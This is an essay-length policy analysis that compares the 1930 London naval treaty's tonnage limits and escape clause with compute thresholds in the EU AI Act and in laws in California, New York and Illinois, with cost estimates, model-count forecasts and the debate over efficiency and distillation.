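The failure at Geneva helped the supporters of a big American navy, and in February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more large cruisers. Britain then had a reason to settle, and the Labour government that took office in June wanted to do so. Ramsay MacDonald, the Prime Minister, reduced the British requirement from seventy cruisers to fifty and reached a broad understanding with President Hoover before the five powers met in London in January 1930.

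The treaty they signed in April limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only for Britain, the United States and Japan. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the tonnages.

| Type of ship | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 (at most 18 ships) | 146,800 (at most 15) | 108,400 (at most 12) | 60% |
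| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

A rule that let the United States trade large cruisers for small ones settled the quarrel that had wrecked the Geneva conference. The United States could give up any of its last three large cruisers and build 15,166 tons of smaller ones in place of each. If it gave up all three, it would have 150,000 tons of large cruisers and 188,998 tons of small ones, a total of 338,998 tons against Britain's 339,000. It could therefore choose between more large guns and equal tonnage, and neither government had to admit that the other had been right about which cruiser was better.

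Japan's limits were also a bargain across types of ship. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage in large cruisers and 78,000 tons of submarines. It received only 60 percent and 52,700 tons, but the submarine figure gave it equality with the other two powers, and its tonnage for all the ships in the table came to just under 70 percent of the American total. Including more types of ship gave the negotiators more to trade, although it is usually thought to make agreement harder. Japan could accept a low limit on one type because it had a high limit on another.

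The treaty's limits on large cruisers did not require any cuts. Britain had already laid down the fifteen it was allowed and Japan its twelve, and the United States could add eight to its ten. The submarine limit of 52,700 tons was stricter. It was below the 60,000 tons that Hughes had offered Britain and the United States in December 1921, and the American navy would have to scrap many of its old boats to meet it.

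All five powers signed the rest of the treaty. It extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, except that France and Italy could still build the tonnage they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929. Britain agreed to dispose of five more capital ships, the United States three and Japan one. New submarines could not exceed 2,000 tons or carry guns above 5.1 inches, although each power could have three of up to 2,800 tons. France could count the 2,880-ton *Surcouf*, which carried 8-inch guns, as one of its three. France and Italy accepted the size limits on submarines in principle, but neither ratified the treaty, so these clauses never legally bound them.

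France and Italy stayed out of the tonnage limits because Italy demanded equality with France, at whatever level France chose, and France refused. France had an Atlantic coast and a larger empire to defend, and Britain and the United States would not give it the guarantee of military help that might have persuaded it to build less.

The new limits also shifted some shipbuilding into other categories. Japan had reached its maximum in large cruisers, so from 1931 it built four cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, which counted as small. Its designers allowed for 8-inch guns, which the navy fitted after the treaty expired. Japan also built torpedo boats meant to fall within the treaty's exemption for surface warships of up to 600 tons. It packed so many weapons onto them that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934. This is clearer evidence for Knox and Bull than anything from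 the 1920s, because the Japanese designed these ships around particular limits in the treaty.

### The escape clause

Britain, Japan and the United States had accepted tonnage limits in the London treaty, while France and Italy remained free to build. Article 21 therefore let any of the three exceed its limits if it thought that new construction by a country outside them materially affected its security. It had to notify the other two of the increase it required and the reasons, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

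The 1922 treaty had only allowed a worried government to call a conference. The new clause let that government judge the danger for itself and exceed its limit without anyone's consent.

If France had started building many submarines and Britain had decided it needed 30,000 more tons of destroyers to hunt them, Britain's destroyer limit would have risen by a fifth, from 150,000 tons to 180,000. The United States could then have added 30,000 tons and Japan 21,100. A French decision about submarines in the Mediterranean could therefore have led to more Japanese destroyers in the Pacific, although France and Japan had no dispute over either.

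France and Italy thus had influence over limits they had not accepted. They could not block the treaty, which came into force without them in October 1930, or tighten its limits, but either could give Britain grounds to loosen the limits for all three. The British government knew this and spent the following months trying to arrange a separate naval agreement between France and Italy, but a draft of March 1931 failed over disagreement about its interpretation. In July 1936, a few months before the treaty expired, Britain used the clause to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

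The London treaty fits poorly with the French view of 1927 that rules for light vessels concerned all the world's navies. It limited three more types of ship than the Washington treaty, but only three governments accepted the limits, compared with five in 1922. No country with a small navy had to consent. Article 21 covered warship building by any country that had not accepted the limits, including Peru or Greece, but the three powers wrote it with France and Italy in mind.

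The French were right that the choice of ship changed which states mattered. France and Italy had counted for little in battleships, but their submarines and cruisers could change how many ships Britain thought it needed. The other three powers therefore needed either their agreement or some protection against their refusal. The escape clause gave them that protection, but it meant the limit would hold only as long as France and Italy did not build too much.

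Hall concludes that the breakdown of the naval treaties showed the weakness of a system that did not cover every country or every kind of weapon. Germany's rearmament in the 1930s supports his point about countries. But Japan, which ended the Washington limits, was a full member of both treaties. It gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 because it would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain's or America's, and the limits on battleships, cruisers and submarines all lapsed at the end of 1936.

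## The case that compute thresholds confine rules to a few developers

Some researchers expect a law with a compute threshold to bind only a few rich companies, much as the price of battleships helped five governments settle their limits among themselves. Unlike a state facing a naval treaty, a company can't avoid such a law by refusing to sign it.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the best measure for picking out the general-purpose AI models that regulators should examine more closely. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues make much the same case for a legal audience in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

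The argument starts from research on "scaling laws", which has found that AI models trained with more compute tend to make smaller errors in predicting their data. Models that make smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. More people will also rely on it, which makes its failures more harmful.

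Heim and Koessler accept that these links are all imperfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Suppose that compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk each had a correlation of 0.8. In a simple linear model with no other connection between them, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

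Heim and Koessler therefore want a compute threshold only as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would have to notify the government, test its model and assess the risks. The test results, rather than the amount of compute, would then determine which safeguards it needed. The developer could take a few precautions before the results came in, but should be able to drop any that proved unnecessary. Their general rule is that the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties it should trigger. They compare this to an EU law on online platforms, which requires a platform to assess its risks to society once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU.

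Regulators can't test a model's capabilities until it exists, but a developer can work out the compute before training starts, in time to protect the model against theft while it is being trained. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A company could make its model do badly on a particular test without making it much less useful, but using less compute with the same methods would produce a weaker model. Cloud companies that rent out computers could confirm how much compute a developer had used without seeing its data or model design. Battleships took years to build in plain view, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing, so this check depends on the cloud companies' records.

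Compute also correlates with cost. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a threshold lets regulators target potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. A threshold also leaves regulators with fewer companies to supervise.

The claim applies only to rules about large-scale harm. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute. A small model that screens job applicants can discriminate as easily as a large one, and any general-purpose model can infringe copyright.

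### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters (adjustable values) × training tokens (word-pieces). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

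A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is more than three times the European threshold of 10²⁵ but 36 percent of the 10²⁶ that American states use. Meta released a model of almost exactly this size, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024. To pass 10²⁶, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same text, or about 42 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

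Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model with a trillion parameters that used 40 billion per token would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below the European line despite having more than twice as many parameters as Meta's model, so parameter count alone can be misleading.

Anyone who knows which chips a developer used, and for how long, can check the estimate. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. The training run in the example would occupy 19,000 A100s for ten weeks at that speed, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

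The formula covers only pre-training, the main training run. Developers then improve the model through further training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its outputs. Heim and Koessler would leave this further training out of the count. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The count would therefore miss a large improvement in the model even if it included the extra 1 percent.

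Lawmakers chose to count compute used beyond pre-training. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, and the American state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If developers keep increasing the share of compute they use for these later stages, the broader definition will make more difference than it would have in 2024.

### What a frontier training run costs

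Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. They assumed a developer could rent an H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. Their figures cover only the final run. A developer also has to pay for staff and for earlier experiments and failed attempts.

The $70 million estimate also seems optimistic about speed. At $1.80 an hour, $70 million buys about 39 million chip-hours. To finish 10²⁶ operations in that time, each chip would have to average about 710 trillion operations a second, over 70 percent of its rated maximum. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million H100 hours for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 340 trillion a second per chip. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ would have cost about $146 million.

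Heim and Koessler report that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every 2.1 years, while the compute used in large training runs grew about fourfold a year. These trends imply that spending on the largest runs nearly tripled each year. Pistillo and colleagues also found that training costs had risen dramatically even though each operation had become cheaper.

Developers rarely publish the cost of their largest runs, so a figure for the end of 2026 has to be an extrapolation. A developer that trained a model the size of Meta's in mid-2024 and then kept up with fourfold growth a year would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If prices followed their trend, the computing for that run would cost roughly $400 million at Heim and Koessler's speed or $800 million at Meta's. Strong demand for chips could easily have moved their price off the trend.

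By the same method, a run of exactly 10²⁶ would cost about $30 million to $65 million at the end of 2026. Reaching a fixed threshold is therefore getting cheaper even as frontier training gets more expensive. The price of a 35,000-ton battleship did not fall this way during the 1920s. The high cost of frontier training can keep the number of frontier developers small while others still cross the threshold.

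### The laws

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the figure.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft | 2 August 2025 |
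| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | All frontier developers: publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days. Large ones also: publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report on risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Much as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers also: file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 |
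| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Much as in New York. Large developers also: hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audit |

Under the EU Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or reach are comparable. The Act therefore treats compute much as Heim and Koessler recommend, as a first indication that other evidence can overturn. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the line, which may be before training ends. The Act also places lighter duties, including some on copyright, on developers of general-purpose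 models below the line.

The three American laws have nearly identical definitions. California's, as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls a model above 10²⁶ a "frontier model" and anyone who trains one a "frontier developer". The law mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

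In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. A start-up that uses 10²³ operations to adapt someone else's published model therefore does not qualify. Heim and Koessler had worried that counting fine-tuning would bring in many small companies, and this wording largely avoids that.

New York's law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. They would hardly need the exemption if they were certain to stay below the compute threshold. But few universities could pay even $30 million for a single training run, so the exemption probably matters little for now.

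The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest by requiring an outside audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, but the act does not let the auditor decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

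All three states can reach companies based elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to people in those states. That would include every major frontier developer, though only a handful of models are above the compute threshold so far. The naval powers had no way to bind outsiders this easily. Britain could not make Peru limit its submarines by threatening to bar them from British ports, but a Chinese or French company that wants customers in New York has to follow New York's rules. A company that does no business there has much less to fear from a fine.

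The New York and Illinois laws define the "persons" they cover as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. A government department that trained its own model would apparently be exempt, however much compute it used.

### Why the American laws also look at revenue

Earlier American bills used the cost of a model as a test, rather than its developer's revenue. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the first version of New York's law used the same two tests.

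A cost test raises the compute line automatically as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million would have bought 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 and would buy about 3.3 × 10²⁶ at the end of 2026. Better chips alone would therefore not bring a small company under the law. However, a cost is easier to dispute than a count of operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would have fallen below the $100 million line at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million, but above it at the $146 million implied by Meta's speed.

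California's SB 53 divides frontier developers by revenue rather than cost, and those with more than $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York replaced its own compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, and Illinois followed. Revenue is easier to establish than the cost of one training run because it appears in a company's accounts. The test includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a corporation can't avoid it by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

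In SB 53's findings, the legislature calls for tracking the most advanced AI systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes that keep the fuller duties on "well-resourced" developers. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify who meets them. Heim and Koessler gave the same reasons for using compute. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to make any change to the compute threshold.

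The cost estimates suggest that the revenue test is not redundant, because a company could cross 10²⁶ without being large. A run of that size, at $30 million to $65 million, would cost a company just below the $500 million line between 6 and 13 percent of its annual revenue. A new company with no sales could pay for it with money from investors.

The test considerably changes what such a company has to do. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and one has $400 million in revenue and the other $600 million. Both have to report critical incidents and publish basic information about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. Only the second has to publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, only the second can be fined for failing to publish or report, up to $1 million for a first violation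 and $3 million for later ones.

Yet the two models could be equally dangerous. The revenue test is a sensible way to decide who can afford to write frameworks and hire auditors, but a company's sales are a poor measure of what its model can do. The combination gives the lightest supervision to a company that can train a frontier model but has little revenue, and such a company may also have fewer people working on safety than a large one.

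This gap matters little as long as nearly every frontier company earns far more than $500 million or belongs to a group that does. The revenue test may also reflect political compromise as much as any judgement about compute. New York adopted it while aligning its law with California's, and using one definition across several states makes compliance easier. The EU regulates without a revenue test, although its lower compute threshold is likely to cover more small developers.

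The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, could pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

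## The case that the compute line will not hold

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because computing gets cheaper and developers buy more of it. Critics conclude that the laws will burden too many developers. Developers have also learned to build capable models with less compute, and some of these models stay below the threshold. Critics conclude from this that the laws will miss dangerous models, and a badly placed threshold could cause both problems at once.

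### Models, developers and countries

In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute developers use, listed 33 published models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The models came from far fewer developers and home countries.

| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 33 | 2 |
| Developers | 12 | 2 |
| Countries | 4 | 1 |

The twelve developers were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection in the United States, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. American companies had trained 26 of the 33 models, including 19 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

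These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated a model's compute from its test scores. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known compute. Several models were just above the line, including Aramco's and Huawei's at 1.1 × 10²⁵. Another 22 models might have been above it, and some of those, such as the Chinese video model Kling, would have added a developer to the list.

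Of the two models estimated above 10²⁶, only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, is clearly over it. The estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was speculative, and the researchers thought the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. More than two models could also be above 10²⁶, because eight models from OpenAI and Google had no numerical estimate.

The European Commission's recent enforcement gives a rough idea of the number of AI developers in 2026. In August the Commission gained broad powers to investigate AI companies, and by 1 September it had sent requests for information to more than thirty, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about twenty had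 received questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

Ten is within the range expected by the independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. They wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. But the Commission chose the ten for how advanced their models were and did not publish their names, so others may have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP without receiving a letter about safety.

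### Forecasts to the end of 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of one source's estimate of 3.4, which got three-quarters of the weight, and the 6.3 suggested by data on past training. They also assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

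The division of training compute among models of different sizes is based on a pattern in the data for 2017 to 2023. Models ten times as large received, as a group, about ten times as much compute. Each of those models also used about ten times as much, so every tenfold range of sizes contained roughly the same number of models. A fixed threshold therefore covers another range each time the largest training run grows tenfold.

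The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two rows are running totals, and the last counts only the models released in that year.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| More than a tenth of the largest run so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

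The last row hardly changes because the count depends on the largest model's share of the year's training compute, not on the total. In a typical run of the forecast, that share is about 16 percent, so the total is 6.3 times the largest model. About 90 percent of the total, or 5.7 times the largest model, goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they average 0.39 times the largest. Dividing 5.7 by 0.39 gives between 14 and 15 models. The stable count depends on an assumption that the largest model's share will not rise or fall steadily. If a few companies pulled far ahead of the rest, a moving threshold would cover fewer models.

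Kumar and Manning fitted their method to data from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on the same years. The true counts fell inside all their intervals, but this is weak evidence that the method can predict new years.

Later counts are a better test of the forecast, though they cover only a few months. The forecasters reported 24 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's list had 33 by the middle of 2025. At that pace there would have been about 42 by the end of the year, near the forecast's median of 45. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens more models were likely to pass the European line within months, which also fits the forecast. The forecast for 10²⁶ is harder to check. The low end of its range for 2025 was three models. The mid-year list had two with estimates that high, but some of the eight without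 estimates may also have passed the line.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects the largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of runs, then adds smaller models in their historical proportions. It forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they use the same database, which includes only models that were well known, widely used, expensive or technically important, so both probably undercount models far below the frontier.

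Neither forecast gives a number of developers. In mid-2025 there was an average of 2.75 models above 10²⁵ per developer. If that ratio held, 165 models would mean 60 developers, far more than the European drafters had in mind. If the number of developers stayed at fifteen, each would have to release an average of eleven such models, which is plausible over several years, since OpenAI already had eight. The actual number of developers will probably fall between fifteen and 60. A running total also counts companies that have stopped competing, such as Inflection, which remained on the list although Microsoft had hired most of its staff in 2024.

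The cost estimates for a run of 10²⁶ imply that one of 10²⁵ would cost about $3 million to $6.5 million at the end of 2026, which many companies and some universities could pay. A line at that price seems unlikely to limit a rule to a dozen developers for long, unless few others want to train a large general-purpose model when they can adapt a published one for much less.

### More capability for the same compute

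Even a perfect count of the models above a threshold would leave out capable models below it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take 10²⁵ a little over two years later. The estimate ranged from five to fourteen months per halving, so the same tenfold reduction could take from about a year and a half to nearly four years.

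Individual models also show the effect. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This was less than a tenth of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI found similar cases when it checked its method of estimating compute from test scores. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European line, but the real figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it.

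Two of the 2024 models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were above 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates. Its much better GLM-5, released in February 2026, used 40 billion parameters per token and 28.5 trillion tokens, or about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. Unless later training added nearly half as much again, GLM-5 was below the regulatory threshold that the two older models had exceeded.

Using more compute when a model runs is another way around a limit on training compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters needs 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about a hundred times as many operations. The second answer may be much better, but the training compute is 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in both cases. Epoch AI could not estimate the training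 compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because the extra reasoning had raised the scores. Capacity for this kind of use is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold.

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a published 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from one of Google's models. The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a mathematics contest. The fine-tuned model solved 15, and 17 when it was made to reason for longer. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips, or about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly three millionths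 of the compute used to train the original model.

Thirty contest problems are a narrow test, and the method worked because the original model had already learned a great deal. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, shows more clearly what the stronger model contributes. DeepSeek tried two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47 percent on that contest, whereas training on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning, brought it to 73 percent. R1 itself scored about the same as OpenAI's o1, though o1 was probably above the European line and R1 was well below it.

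The definitions in the laws only partly account for this. The EU counts the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, but that is a tiny fraction of the compute someone else used to train the model that generated it. An earlier version of New York's law would have covered models distilled from a frontier model above a certain cost. A developer could avoid a threshold by relying more heavily on methods that the count misses, and even developers with no wish to avoid it have reason to use those methods, because they save money.

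All of these gains reach the public fastest through open-weight models, which anyone with enough computers can run and change. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cyberattack and defence by Epoch AI's index, and it matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Rules that require a developer to monitor its users do little once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, and on this evidence that happened within about half a year.

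### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made most of this argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), before DeepSeek's models made it familiar. She concluded that compute thresholds, as governments had written them, were short-sighted and likely to fail to reduce risk.

She pointed out that small recent models often beat large older ones. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which came out about seven months later with less than a twentieth of the parameters. She also listed ways of improving a model that add little to its training compute, such as better data, fine-tuning, and giving it tools or more time to reason. She argued that scaling laws predict a model's average error much better than they predict any particular ability, and that there was therefore no scientific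 reason to expect danger to begin at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

The Falcon example makes the gap look larger than it is under the laws, which count operations, because Llama 3 8B trained on about four times as much text as Falcon. Llama 3 8B used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and Falcon used roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as much. That is still a large gap for models released seven months apart, and the later examples are stronger. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, similarly criticised the EU Act, arguing that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

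Heim and Koessler answer that a first filter does not have to measure risk accurately, since tests come afterwards. This works well when a harmless model crosses the line. Its developer has to test it and can then ask for relief. But it does not help when a dangerous model stays below the line, because nobody has to test that model. Nearly all of Hooker's examples are of this second kind of error.

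Pilz, Heim and Brown give a better answer in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More efficient methods let small developers reach existing capabilities, but also let large developers reach new ones. The companies with the most compute should therefore usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and a rule that covers them can give everyone else some warning. The six- or seven-month lag of open models behind closed ones in cyber capabilities is consistent with this.

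A warning is useful only if someone can act on it in time. Six months may be enough to fix known flaws in widely used software, but is probably not enough to stockpile a vaccine. Hooker is right that a fixed threshold will stop covering everyone who can build a model of a given ability, but, as her critics point out, it still covers the developers who will probably build one first. The threshold is therefore much more useful for learning about new dangers than for containing existing ones.

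Hooker's recommendations are closer to her opponents' views than her conclusion suggests. She would still use compute, but with thresholds that move with the models being released and an index that combines compute with other evidence of risk.

### Moving the line, testing the model or regulating the company

The European experts who led the code's drafting asked the Commission to update the threshold, to give developers a quick way to contest it, and to consider measures other than compute. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 shows most clearly how the main proposals would affect particular developers.

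| Trigger | Developers it would add to those above 10²⁵ | Developers it would drop |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed line at 10²⁶ | None | All but xAI and Anthropic, by the available estimates |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | None | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu, Mistral, Aramco, Nvidia, Inflection |
| Tests of capability | Those with efficient models, such as DeepSeek | Those with large but unremarkable models |
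| A company's spending on AI | Large companies that keep each model below the line | Small companies, even if one of their models is very capable |

The largest training run on the list was Grok-3, and a tenth of its compute is 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six models with numerical estimates were above that level, and they came from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, all American companies. Meta's model was still in training. Only xAI and Anthropic had models estimated above 10²⁶ FLOP, though some of the OpenAI and Google models without estimates may also have been above it.

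Raising the line is the easiest change, because the Commission can do it without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher line to ease the burden on their own companies. Mistral was the only European developer on the list, and its largest model was at 2.1 × 10²⁵, so a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would have taken it off the list. Like the naval powers when they chose which ships to limit, governments may prefer a line that leaves out their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the line and giving developers a way to argue that their model was safe.

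The Commission has moved slowly. In February 2026, an internal note gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold but not the criteria for designating models by other means, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Commission may have narrowed the rule in practice, without changing the threshold, by sending its safety questions to about ten companies.

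A line that moves with the largest training run would not need such reviews. But someone would have to know how large that run is, and a rival's new model could change a developer's duties. The line would also rise past models that are still dangerous. If it were set at a tenth of the largest run, and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, a model at the frontier today would fall below it in about twenty months. Another company could then train an identical model without any of the duties that applied to the first.

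A moving line is right if society adapts to each new ability, because then only the most advanced models need close attention. But if some abilities stay dangerous however common they become, a moving line releases developers too early. The EU Act has a fixed line, but it defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which suits a moving line better. The American laws define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage. A moving line suits that definition less well, because fifty deaths are just as serious after a newer model appears.

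Capability tests deal with this more directly. The EU Act already lets the European Commission designate a model below the line, and under the Commission's guidance a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide the matter. Such a test would cover DeepSeek-R1 if regulators thought o1 dangerous. It could also exempt Aramco's model, and perhaps Google's and OpenAI's video models, which used a lot of compute but can't write code or advise on chemistry.

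Tests are expensive and have to come after most of the training, when a thief could already steal the model. Virkkunen told reporters that the models had become so advanced that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate, and that good evaluation took expertise and time. A low compute threshold is still one of the cheapest ways to choose which of thousands of models to test. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 would both have exceeded a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Many harmless models would too, but that matters much less if exceeding the threshold only obliges a developer to run a standard test and report the score.

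In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, for example once a company's yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. This would cover risks that don't belong to a single model, such as weak security or internal use of unreleased models, and it would apply whether the company used its computers to train models or to run them. A large developer could not leave the scheme by making each model more efficient.

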